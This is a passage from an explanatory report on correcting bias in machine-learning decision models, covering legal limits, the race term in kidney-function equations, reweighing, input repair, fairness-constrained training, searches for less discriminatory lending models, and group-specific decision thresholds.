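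The Office of Legal Counsel now argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That is hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate impact claim, which the Justice Department accepts in a narrower form. Under that step, an employer can lose a case by refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity, yet on the office's view it might also break the law by adopting the alternative to reduce the disparity. The department supports its argument only with a ruling about government decisions and a dissent, so the argument is far from settled law for private employers.

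| Correction | How it uses race or sex | Legal position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a faulty label or remove an irrelevant input | To find the fault | Safest, since the model also becomes a better measure |
| Choose the model with the smallest disparity among equally good ones | To compare models | Defensible, but the Justice Department's opinion creates some risk |
| Train the model to reduce a disparity, then score people without group data | In training | Less certain, since group data shape the model |
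| Set separate thresholds or add points by group | In each decision | Banned for employment tests and risky elsewhere |

European law also limits group-based corrections. In *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to assess each candidate individually and could still choose the man. A model that automatically added points for women would probably fail this test, while a recruiter who favoured the woman when two finalists were equally qualified might pass it.

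## Correcting the training data

A developer who knows how bias entered the data should fix the source of the bias before trying a statistical adjustment. The table lists the options in that order. The last two change patterns in the data without identifying which records are wrong, so they rely more on assumptions.

| Correction | Where the bias entered | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
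| Replace the label | A label that measures the wrong thing | A better record of the outcome |
| Correct a faulty input | A group attribute used as an input, or a bad measurement | Knowledge of the error, and the original measurements |
| Collect more data on a group | An unrepresentative sample | Time, money and a fair way of choosing people |
| Reweight or resample | Past decisions used as labels | Group data for training, and a belief about the true rates |
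| Transform the inputs | Proxies | Group data, often for every new case as well |

Replacing the label can make a large difference, as it did in the hospital model that predicted costs.

### A race term in a kidney test

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys filter out of the blood. An equation converts a patient's creatinine level, age and sex into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is lower when the kidneys work less well. In 1999 researchers added an adjustment for Black patients, based on studies with few Black participants and a false theory about creatinine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). The adjustment raised Black patients' estimates by about 16% to 21%, as Oza (2026) reports in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more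 Black patients access transplants*.

This mattered because American patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their rate falls below 20. Suppose two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the equation without the race term gives both a rate of 18. The white patient qualifies, but the Black patient's estimate is between 18 × 1.16 = 20.9 and 18 × 1.21 = 21.8, so she does not qualify until her kidneys get worse.

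The US transplant network, OPTN, banned race-based equations on 27 July 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the ban did not help Black patients already on the waiting list. To address this, OPTN required hospitals from January 2023 to search those patients' old records and backdate their waiting time to when they would have qualified without the race term.

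A study described in The Philadelphia Inquirer found that more than 21,000 Black candidates were credited with extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. The average wait for a kidney is three to five years. Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings immediately after the change and then levelled off. The rate for other patients did not change significantly, and one commentator took this as evidence that the policy had not harmed them. But the overall transplant rate was rising at the time, which could have hidden a small loss.

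The correction missed many people, and fewer than a third of Black candidates received extra time. Some of the others had no earlier test results because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed, and some hospitals may have lacked the staff to search old files. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one hospital, of whom only 109 received extra time and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records.

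Other critics argue that the equation was only part of the problem. A study described in Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* found that changing the equation is probably not enough to achieve health equity, because other inequalities remain. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports that transplant rates have begun to fall again and experts blame obstacles to getting on the transplant waiting list.

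Removing a group term does not guarantee a more accurate estimate either. If two groups had different creatinine levels at the same level of kidney function, an equation that ignored this would overestimate kidney function in one group and underestimate it in the other. Errors in both directions matter when doctors use the estimate to set drug doses. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and American pharmacy organisations now also recommend race-free equations for this purpose. Comparing the estimates with direct measurements of kidney function in each group shows whether removing the term makes them more accurate.

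Word In Black (2026) reports that at least ten patients have also sued the United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit that managed the waiting list, and that a judge refused to dismiss their lawsuits in September 2025. In a proposed class action, the network argues that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*.

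Old medical records still contain eGFR values calculated with the race term. Deleting the race column does not remove the term's effect on these values, so a developer who trains a model on them should first recalculate them from the original creatinine results.

### More data on a group

In his lecture slides, Asudeh (2020) distinguishes bias in a dataset's rows (too few people from some group) from bias in its columns (proxies). Collecting more data helps only with bias in the rows and does not correct a bad label.

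The training data for Rotterdam's welfare model included only 52 people under 27. Copying each of their records 17 times would have given young people their proper share of the data, but the data would still have described only 52 of them. To estimate a fraud rate of around 21% to within 5 percentage points, the city needed a random sample of about 255 young people.

Collecting such data can itself do harm. Each extra case in Rotterdam would have meant investigating someone who had probably done nothing wrong. A lender that approves a sample of applicants it would normally refuse must accept the losses.

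### Reweighing

Employers who suspect that their past decisions were biased, but cannot tell which ones, can change how much each case counts in training. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each case the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of the data that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the actual share. Suppose an employer hired 30 of 60 applicants from group A and 10 of 40 from group B.

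| | People | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 30 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 24 |
| A, rejected | 30 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 36 |
| B, hired | 10 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 16 |
| B, rejected | 30 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 24 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 40% in both groups (24/60 for A and 16/40 for B). In training, a mistake about a hired person from B counts twice as much as a mistake about a hired person from A.

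When a training method cannot use weights, resampling gets the same effect by duplicating some records and dropping others until each row has its weighted number of people. Kamiran and Calders also tested a version that duplicates or drops borderline cases first, because bias is most likely to have changed the outcome in those cases. A more drastic option is to change labels. In this example, relabelling the six strongest rejected applicants from B as hired, and the six weakest hired applicants from A as rejected, would also make both rates 40%.

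All these methods assume that the two groups deserve the same hiring rate, and treat the whole difference in their labels as error. This may be reasonable for an employer with a history of discrimination. It is a bad assumption if the labels reliably record loan defaults and the groups default at different rates, because the model will then underestimate one group's risk and overestimate the other's.

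Reweighing also leaves every individual label unchanged. A woman whom recruiters unfairly rejected is still labelled as a rejection, although her example gets less weight in training. Kamiran and Calders also measured accuracy against the original labels, so if those are biased, a corrected model may lose less real accuracy than it appears to.

### Why a gap can remain

Equal rates in the weighted data do not guarantee equal rates in the model's decisions. Suppose the employer's model has one input, whether the applicant has a degree.

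| | With a degree | Without a degree |
|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 25 | 5 |
| A, rejected | 10 | 20 |
| B, hired | 8 | 2 |
| B, rejected | 4 | 26 |
| Hiring rate, unweighted | 70% | 13% |
| Hiring rate, weighted | 68% | 14% |

With a threshold of 50%, the model selects everyone with a degree, whether or not the developer uses the weights. It selects 35 of the 60 people in A (58%) and 12 of the 40 in B (30%). The weights removed the link between group and hiring, but the model uses degrees to make its predictions, and degrees are still linked to group.

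The effect of correcting the data depends on the training method. Kamiran and Calders predicted which of 48,842 Americans had high incomes. Without any correction, a decision tree predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, by 16.5 percentage points, and deleting sex from the inputs made no real difference. Resampling the borderline cases cut the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. The same correction cut the gap from 17.9 points to 0.1 for a model that compares each person with the seven most similar people in the data.

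Amsterdam reweighted its training data to correct its welfare model, and had to check the result on new applications.

### Searching for better weights

A developer can also search for weights that work well with a particular model, instead of calculating them from a formula. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) started with 20 random sets of weights and trained a model with each. They kept the sets that gave the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, mixed and slightly altered them to produce new ones, and repeated this for 50 generations.

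They compared these evolved weights with Kamiran and Calders' formula and with equal weights on eleven datasets, including two on depression after childbirth. The evolved weights did significantly better than both alternatives on ten datasets when the aims were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only two when the aims were accuracy and similar false negative rates. Across all the datasets, the formula was not significantly better than equal weights on either fairness measure.

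The comparison somewhat favours the evolved weights because Saini and colleagues scored each method on the whole range of trade-offs it produced, and a search through many weights naturally produces a wider range than a fixed formula.

They also give an example of how a search can go wrong. A model selects nobody from a group of two and three people from a group of four, a gap of 75 points. After reweighting, it selects only one of the four. The gap falls to 25 points and accuracy stays the same, but two people are worse off and nobody has gained. A developer should therefore check each group's selection rate as well as the difference between them.

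Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, choose weights by estimating how each training case affects each group. The approximate change in group a's total error if the developer removed case i is

Σ gⱼ · H⁻¹gᵢ, summed over every member j of group a

Here gᵢ describes how the error on case i changes as the model's weights change, and H describes how sharply the average error curves around the best fit. The method reduces the influence of cases whose removal would help the disadvantaged group more than the advantaged one, while keeping the loss in performance within a set limit. It can estimate the effect of removing each case without retraining the model each time.

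The table shows the gap in selection rates, in percentage points, for a small neural network. The middle column gives results for a simpler method, related to reweighing, that makes every combination of group and label count equally.

| Dataset and group attribute | No correction | Equal weight for each combination | Influence-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 0.7 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
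| German credit, age | 13.5 | 25.3 | 4.0 |
| Law school, sex | 3.9 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Income, sex | 19.3 | 20.2 | 17.3 |
| COMPAS, race | 16.0 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| Crime by community, race | 43.2 | 32.0 | 38.2 |
| Use of medical care, race | 11.6 | 8.7 | 7.1 |

The simple weights widened the gap on four of the seven datasets and lowered accuracy on the law school data by 14 points. The influence-based weights narrowed the gap on all seven and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points, but they left most of the gap in the income and crime data. The figures have no confidence intervals, and the German credit data cover only 1,000 people, so the large differences in that row may be partly due to chance.

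### Repairing the inputs

Reweighing leaves proxies in the data. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, change the inputs so that they no longer differ between groups. For each numerical input, the procedure finds a person's rank within their own group and replaces their value with the median of the groups' values at that rank, which is the midpoint when there are two groups.

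In their invented example, women average 550 on a test with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average. Both receive a repaired score of 625. The order within each group stays the same, and the score no longer reveals anyone's sex. A developer who wants a milder correction can move each value only part of the way:

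new value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

With λ = 0.5, the woman gets 687.5 and the man 562.5.

The loss of performance varies greatly between datasets. Feldman and colleagues measured performance as the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Full repair lowered it from about 74% to 72% on income data, and from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing, on the German credit data. Like reweighing, the method treats every difference between the groups as something to remove, including differences that predict repayment.

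It also requires every new applicant's group, because it ranks applicants within their groups. Using the group this way in an American employment test would break the ban on adjusting scores by sex or race. *Repairing without Retraining*, by Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), adjusts only the disadvantaged group's inputs, so an organisation can correct a model it cannot retrain, but the method faces the same legal difficulty. A neutral attribute can sometimes replace the group. Under a 1997 law, Texas admitted the top tenth of every high-school class to its state university, which in effect ranked pupils within their schools instead of their races.

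Feldman and colleagues' procedure repairs each input separately, so group information can survive in combinations of inputs. Suppose half of each group rents a home and half of each group owns a car. Neither fact alone reveals a person's group. But if the renters own the cars in group A and the homeowners own them in group B, the two facts together identify everyone's group. The procedure also handles only inputs with a natural order, so Feldman and colleagues had to delete the others, such as occupation, in their experiments.

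They therefore recommend testing whether a model can still predict the group from the repaired inputs. The test uses the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups, which is 50% for pure guessing. If a model selects a share β of the disadvantaged group, it cannot fail the four-fifths rule as long as every possible predictor of group membership has an error rate above

½ − β/8

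If the model selects 40% of the group, the limit is 45%. If it selects 5%, the limit is 49.4%, which is so close to the 50% expected from guessing that few datasets will pass. The guarantee also depends on having found the best predictor. An auditor who tries only a weak one may wrongly clear the data.

### Representations that hide the group

A learned representation replaces the whole set of inputs with a new set of numbers. One network produces these numbers, a second uses them to predict the label, and a third uses them to predict the group. Training adjusts the first network to make the second more accurate and the third less accurate. In principle, this can hide the group even when a combination of inputs, such as renting and car ownership, would reveal it. Repairing each input separately misses such combinations.

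The group can become visible again in several ways. The third network may have been too weak, and a better one trained later could recover the group from the same numbers. A company may add a new input, such as a postcode, after training. The label can also reveal the group. In the hiring example, group A makes up 60% of applicants but 75% of those hired. A representation that predicts those decisions perfectly must carry some information about the group, so hiding the group completely makes predictions of the label less accurate.

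Yang and colleagues report an extreme case of that loss. They tested FairMap, which learns a random transformation of the data to remove bias. On the bank marketing data, a model trained on the original inputs ranked a random customer who subscribed above a random one who did not 97% of the time. After the transformation, this fell to 51%, which is almost chance, and a model that ranks people that poorly is no use to a bank however small its gap. FairMap was a competitor to their own method, and better settings might have preserved more information.

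## Training a model under a fairness constraint

Reweighing can leave a gap because it changes the data without checking what the model then decides. A developer can instead make the gap part of the training objective. The constrained version sets a limit, ε, on the gap:

minimise error, subject to gap ≤ ε

The penalised version sets a price, λ:

minimise error + λ × gap

Suppose a developer has six candidate models, with error and gap both in percentage points.

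| Model | Error | Gap | Best when ε is | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 18 | 18 or more | below 0.06 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 10 | 10 to 18 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 15.4 | 7 | 7 to 10 | never |
| 4 | 16.0 | 4 | 4 to 7 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 0 | below 4 | above 1 |
| 6 | 17.0 | 12 | never | never |

Lowering ε or raising λ moves the choice down the table from model 1 to model 5. A λ of 0.5 means the developer would accept half a point more error to narrow the gap by one point. The constraint is easier to explain to outsiders because ε is in the same units as the tolerance an organisation sets in advance.

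On a graph with the gap along the bottom and the error up the side, models 1 to 5 form a curve called the Pareto frontier. No model on the curve has both a lower error and a smaller gap than another. Model 6 lies above the curve because model 2 is better on both measures. From right to left, the curve is nearly flat and then climbs steeply. Removing the first 8 points of the gap adds half a point of error, and removing the last 4 adds 4 points. *FairRF* (d'Alosio and Moussa, 2026) presents a search that returns a set of such models, so that someone who knows the application can choose between them.

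No value of λ selects model 3, because model 3 lies slightly above the straight line between models 2 and 4. A developer who used model 2 for a random half of applicants and model 4 for the rest would get the same 7-point gap as model 3 with a lower error of 15.25%.

Training a model to have a small gap between groups is harder than choosing one from a list. A tiny change to a model's weights often changes no decisions, so the gap can't guide a method that learns in small steps. Many methods therefore use a smoother substitute, such as the correlation between score and group, but zero correlation doesn't guarantee a zero gap. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.3 and half 0.7, the correlation is zero, yet a threshold of 0.6 selects half of the second group and nobody from the first.

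### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, avoid the substitute by turning the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems. Their objective is

error + Σ λₖ × (violationₖ − limitₖ)

Each constraint k has its own price λₖ, called a multiplier. For demographic parity, the constraints keep each group's selection rate within ε of the overall rate. The method works as follows:

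1. Train an ordinary model with multipliers that cancel out, so that fairness has no effect yet.
2. Measure how far the model exceeds each limit, and raise the multipliers on the limits it exceeds.
3. Convert the multipliers into a surcharge for selecting people from the favoured group and a discount for selecting people from the other.
4. Retrain the same kind of model on examples reweighted to reflect these costs.
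5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until neither a different model nor different multipliers would change the objective by more than a small amount.
6. Keep all the models, and for each new applicant use one of them at random.

In the hiring example, group A makes up 60% of applicants and group B 40%. Suppose selecting someone from A adds a penalty of 0.2. Selecting someone from B then reduces the penalty by 0.3, because the two adjustments must balance across all applicants. An ordinary mistake adds a penalty of 1.

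| | Cost of selecting | Cost of rejecting | Label in the next round | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 0.2 | 1 | Select | 0.8 |
| A, rejected | 1.2 | 0 | Reject | 1.2 |
| B, hired | −0.3 | 1 | Select | 1.3 |
| B, rejected | 0.7 | 0 | Reject | 0.7 |

Each applicant's label is the decision with the lower penalty, and the weight is the difference between the two penalties. These weights resemble Kamiran and Calders', but the reductions method keeps adjusting them in response to the model's decisions. If it reduces the penalty for selecting applicants from B by more than 1, it also changes the labels of rejected applicants in that group, because selecting them then carries a lower penalty than rejecting them.

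The result can still be bad. The employer's model had only one input, a degree, and selected 58% of group A and 30% of group B. Once the surcharge passes about 1.1, the optimal rule is to reject everyone. To bring the gap down to 10 points, the method would apply the degree rule to a random 35% of applicants and reject the rest. Group B's selection rate would fall from 30% to 11%, and the error would rise from 21% to 33%. More informative inputs would usually allow a better result, and the developer can add a minimum selection rate as another constraint.

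Random mixing also means that two identical applicants can get different decisions, which is hard to justify to the one who is rejected. As *FIFA* (2022) points out, the organisation must also store every model in the mix, which takes a lot of storage when the models are large. The alternative is a grid search, in which the developer tries a range of penalties, trains one model for each and keeps the best. With two groups and demographic parity, the developer varies only one number. With four groups there are three, and trying every combination of 50 values for each would require 125,000 models.

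Users of the method should also check how the software defines the limit. In the version that *BiMi Sheets* (2025) documents, the limit ε applies to each group's distance from a common reference rate, so the gap between two groups can reach 2ε when one is above that rate and the other is below it.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on data about incomes, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. On people who were not in the training data, it removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, though the error rose noticeably in Dutch census data on occupations. The method does not need the group attribute at decision time, but these tests included it as an input, so the results may overstate how well a model would perform without it. The method also cannot enforce calibration or predictive parity, because the set of people who receive a given prediction changes with the model.

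### Adversarial and worst-group training

Like a learned representation, adversarial training uses a second neural network that tries to guess each person's group, in this case from the first network's score. Training adjusts the first network to minimise

prediction error − α × group-guessing error

where α sets the importance of hiding the group. For equalised odds, the second network also receives the true outcome, so the score may differ between groups only as far as the outcomes do. The typical failure is instability. Each network's task changes as the other one learns, so the gap can swing back and forth instead of settling, and two runs with different random seeds can end with very different models.

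Worst-group training minimises the error of whichever group has the highest error:

minimise the largest of error₁, error₂, …

After each round, the procedure gives more weight to the group with the most mistakes. This avoids making one group worse off just to close a gap, but it often overfits small groups. If a group has only 20 people in the training data, a flexible model can memorise their outcomes. Their training error then falls to zero and the procedure shifts weight to another group, although the model may still predict badly for new members of the small group.

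With any of these methods, a gap can reopen on new data. Suppose training brings two groups' selection rates to 30%, but one group has only 200 people. Sampling error alone gives that group's rate a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and overfitting adds to it. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, for most kinds of model, the uncertainty about whether a constraint will hold shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it is about ten times as large for a group of 100 as for a group of 10,000. *FIFA* combines the reductions method with a technique intended to make fairness carry over to new data when the training data are imbalanced.

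| Method | Group attribute in training? | At decision time? |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint or penalty | Yes | No |
| Reductions method | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training | Yes | No |
| Worst-group training | Yes | No |
| Training many models and choosing one | Only to compare the finished models | No |

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Many American lenders avoid the first four methods. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors for *The Fair Lending Model* and found that lenders often see any use of race in building a model as a risk of disparate treatment. These lenders instead look for a less discriminatory alternative among finished models.

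The search relies on model multiplicity, the fact that many models can be about equally accurate while making different decisions about particular people. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed and the sample of past cases, and these can affect the gap between groups much more than they affect accuracy. A sound search has five steps:

1. Choose the measure of disparity and the lowest acceptable performance.
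2. Divide the data into a training set, a comparison set and a test set.
3. Train many models, varying the seed, the sample, the inputs or the settings.
4. On the comparison set, discard the models that perform too badly and choose the one with the smallest gap.
5. Measure the chosen model once on the test set, and report that figure.

The last step matters because the selected model looks best partly by chance. If 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and each gap is measured with an independent standard error of 2 points, the smallest measured gap will average about 5 points. On fresh data, the same model's measured gap will average 10. Real models share much of their measurement error, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

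In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) ran this kind of search on the US income data and the German credit data. They repeatedly drew up to 100 models from a pool of 10,000, chose the one with the smallest gap and checked it on fresh data. On the income data, the chosen model's gap was smaller than the average candidate's by 4.5 points for decision trees, 1.7 points for logistic regression and about 1 point for random forests, which combine many trees. The chosen random forests also predicted slightly better than average, while the chosen logistic regressions predicted slightly worse.

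There was no significant improvement on the German credit dataset, which is small and had a small initial gap. The model that was best on the comparison set was also best on the test set less than 2% of the time, compared with 1% for picking one of the 100 models at random. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be a mistake to punish a firm for rejecting a model that later turns out to be fairer, since a firm searching in good faith will often reject such a model.

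Methods used in practice are usually simpler. Most of the lenders' staff whom Black and colleagues interviewed described "drop-one" analysis, which means removing each input in turn and retraining the model without it. A few described training thousands of models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Drop-one analysis can miss proxies that substitute for each other. If a model uses both a college's default rate and its graduates' average income, removing either may change little because the other carries much of the same information.

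Lenders also tend to withhold group data, and even test results, from the people who build the models. One engineer described modellers being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its modellers an automatic estimate of the gap, but limits how often they can use it because repeated queries could let them infer applicants' race.

### When to stop searching

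A lender could always train one more model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, worked out when it can reasonably stop. If the smallest gap among t models is u, then with 95% confidence, one more model would narrow the gap on average by no more than

u × [1 − (20(t − 1) + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

If the best gap is 8 points, this limit is 0.6 points after 100 models and 0.08 points after 1,000. The lender can stop once such a small improvement is worth less than the cost of training another model, and can show the calculation to a court.

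Hays and colleagues trained about 4 million models on data about incomes, employment in Alabama and mortgages in New York. The difference in selection rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points from one model to another, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5 points. After about 60 models, each additional model narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a point. The formula for when to stop is conservative, so following it typically meant training tens of models more than necessary.

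These figures probably overstate what a large lender would gain. Each model was trained on at most 3,000 records, whereas lenders may have millions, and models trained on more data should differ less from one another. The guarantee also covers only repeated runs of one random procedure, so a model with different inputs, a different label or a different design could still be better. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing families of models as well as variants within a family, and uses mortgage lending as its case study.

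### How much accuracy to give up

Upstart, an American lending platform, assesses loan applicants using machine learning and information about their education. In 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) reports that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. The firm searched combinations of inputs and settings for an alternative model, and rejected any that created a significant new disparity for another group. It found one that would probably have been a viable replacement, but Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was complete.

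Upstart and its fair lending monitor never agreed on how much performance an alternative model could lose. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor would accept any model whose performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the existing model's. Upstart wanted to test the difference between the two models directly.

The choice of test can decide whether the alternative model is accepted. Suppose the existing model's accuracy is 80%, give or take 1 point, and the alternative's is 79.5%. The monitor would accept the alternative because it falls within that range. But because both models score the same people, the difference between them may be known much more precisely, say 0.5 points give or take 0.2, and Upstart would reject the alternative as significantly worse. Upstart's test is better at detecting a difference,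 but it does not show that the difference matters to the business. In the monitor's actual comparison, the two models were practically indistinguishable when it considered only predictions of default, and not of early repayment. The monitor warned that lenders may rarely adopt an alternative if they insist on exactly equal performance.

*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes three standards that recur in practice for judging whether an alternative model performs well enough. The alternative may be acceptable if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, if it is within the current model's confidence interval, or if it is still better than an earlier version's. A lender's other decisions are evidence of how much performance loss it can tolerate. One of Black and colleagues' interviewees asked why a lender that lets a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before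 retraining it could not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

Upstart later reported that it had developed a form of adversarial training to search for alternatives, but it planned to use the technique against approval disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not validate the technique. Several people told Black and colleagues that lenders do this kind of work mainly because regulators expect it, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 change of position may lead some lenders to do less.

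### Theoretical limits

Laufer and colleagues calculated when a lender can correctly claim that no fairer model is as accurate as its own. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, of whom 800 would repay in the first group and 600 in the second. A perfect model approves exactly these people, so the groups' approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. One way to close the gap with the fewest errors is to reject 200 good borrowers from the first group. That lowers the true positive rate from 100% to 86% (1,200 of 1,400) and leaves the false positive rate at zero.

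Accuracy and equal selection rates therefore have to conflict only if a lender's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by more than 86 percentage points. Few real models come close to that gap. In ProPublica's data, the gap for COMPAS was less than 30 points for either race. The calculation assumes that someone already knows who will repay, so it shows that a fairer model is mathematically possible, but not that a developer could find one with the data available.

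Finding the fairest possible model is also NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But Laufer and colleagues proved that a firm with full information about the population could efficiently get arbitrarily close to the fairest model. The difficulty of finding the exact optimum is therefore a weak excuse for a firm if the law asks only for meaningful improvements.

The hardest problem arises in court, where both sides have already seen the data. An applicant's expert could write a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the lender's old data and the same share of each group in its recent data. The rule would look perfectly accurate and fair but would be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court must judge how an alternative would probably perform on new people, and should be wary of one much more complex than the lender's model. The applicant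 may also lack the data and access needed to build a credible alternative. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) analyses how a claimant with limited resources could establish that one exists.

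## Adjusting scores and decision thresholds

An organisation that cannot retrain its model, perhaps because a vendor supplies it, can still change how it turns scores into decisions. The simplest correction is to set a separate threshold for each group. This requires no access to the training data or the model's inner workings, but the organisation must know the group of everyone it scores. It must also be legally free to use that information in each decision. US law forbids this for employment tests and makes it risky in other settings.

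### Equal true positive rates

Suppose a school district has 100 tutoring places and a model that estimates each pupil's risk of dropping out. Suppose also that the estimates are calibrated in both groups.

| Estimated risk | Group A: pupils | Group A: future dropouts | Group B: pupils | Group B: future dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 12 |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
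| 20% | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 75 | 50 | 90 | 40 |

With a single threshold of 60%, the district reaches 46 of the 50 future dropouts in group A but only 28 of the 40 in group B. If it raises the threshold to 80% for A and lowers it to 40% for B, it reaches the same share of future dropouts in both groups without adding tutoring places. In the table below, precision (also called positive predictive value) is the share of tutored pupils who would otherwise have dropped out.

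| | One threshold: A, B | Separate thresholds: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |
| True positive rate | 92%, 70% | 80%, 80% |
| Precision | 77%, 70% | 80%, 64% |
| Precision for both groups together | 74% | 72% |

Ten pupils from B with a 40% risk gain a place, and ten from A with a 60% risk lose one. The programme therefore reaches two fewer future dropouts in total.

Real scores are less tidy, so an organisation needs a procedure for finding the thresholds. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, used this one:

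1. Rank each group's past cases by score.
2. At each position in the ranking, calculate the share of the group's true cases reached so far.
3. Merge the groups' lists in order of that share, and take people from the top until the places run out.
4. Count how many came from each group, and reserve that many places for the group next time.

### Equalised odds

Groups with equal true positive rates can still have different false positive rates. With separate thresholds, the district tutors 40% of the pupils in A who would have stayed in school anyway, compared with 36% in B. Equalised odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal across groups.

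To find suitable thresholds, Hardt and colleagues plot each group's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The resulting line is the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If one group's curve is higher, the model is better at telling that group's true cases from its other members.

A fixed threshold can reach only the points on a group's curve, but an organisation can also reach points below it by choosing at random between two thresholds. The groups can therefore share any pair of rates that lies under both curves. The best of these pairs lie along whichever curve is lower.

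If the groups' ROC curves cross, a fixed threshold for each group can reach the crossing point, though this may be a poor compromise between the two kinds of error. At other points on the edge of the region achievable for both groups, the group with the higher curve needs randomisation. For example, if a lender's model predicts repayment better for white applicants than for Black applicants, the lender would have to randomise some decisions about white applicants to equalise error rates at those points.

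| Applicants and threshold | Defaulters approved | Reliable borrowers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Black, fixed | 20% | 60% |
| White, fixed | 20% | 75% |
| White, strict | 5% | 40% |
| White, lenient | 35% | 80% |
| White, coin toss between strict and lenient | 20% | 60% |

To match the rates for Black applicants, the lender approves every white applicant above the strict threshold, rejects every white applicant below the lenient one, and randomly approves or rejects those in between.

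Randomisation becomes harder to avoid with more groups because, as *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out, the groups' ROC curves are very unlikely to all meet at one point. The paper also notes that randomisation treats groups differently, because a borderline applicant from one group cannot get the odds offered to another. Tolerating a small gap between groups can help, as in an example from Cruz and Hardt's *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) where a 5-point gap lets every group have a fixed threshold.

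Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups, to estimate what each criterion would cost a lender. They assumed the lender breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of keeping up with all their debts. The lender makes the most money by setting a separate threshold for each race with profit as the only goal.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
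|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalised odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity did, because the lender had to predict as inaccurately for every group as it did for the group it predicted worst. Equalised odds also made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers in every group.

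### Insurance prices

An insurer sets a price for each customer, so it has no decision threshold to adjust. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (Lim, Xu and Zhou, 2026) explains that group-based methods for insurance usually aim for demographic parity. The other main criteria are hard to apply when outcomes and predictions are both amounts of money.

For prices, demographic parity means that every group faces the same range of prices in the same proportions. As in Feldman and colleagues' repair of inputs, an insurer can rank customers within their own group. It then charges each customer

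new price = Σ (group's share of customers × that group's old price at the same rank)

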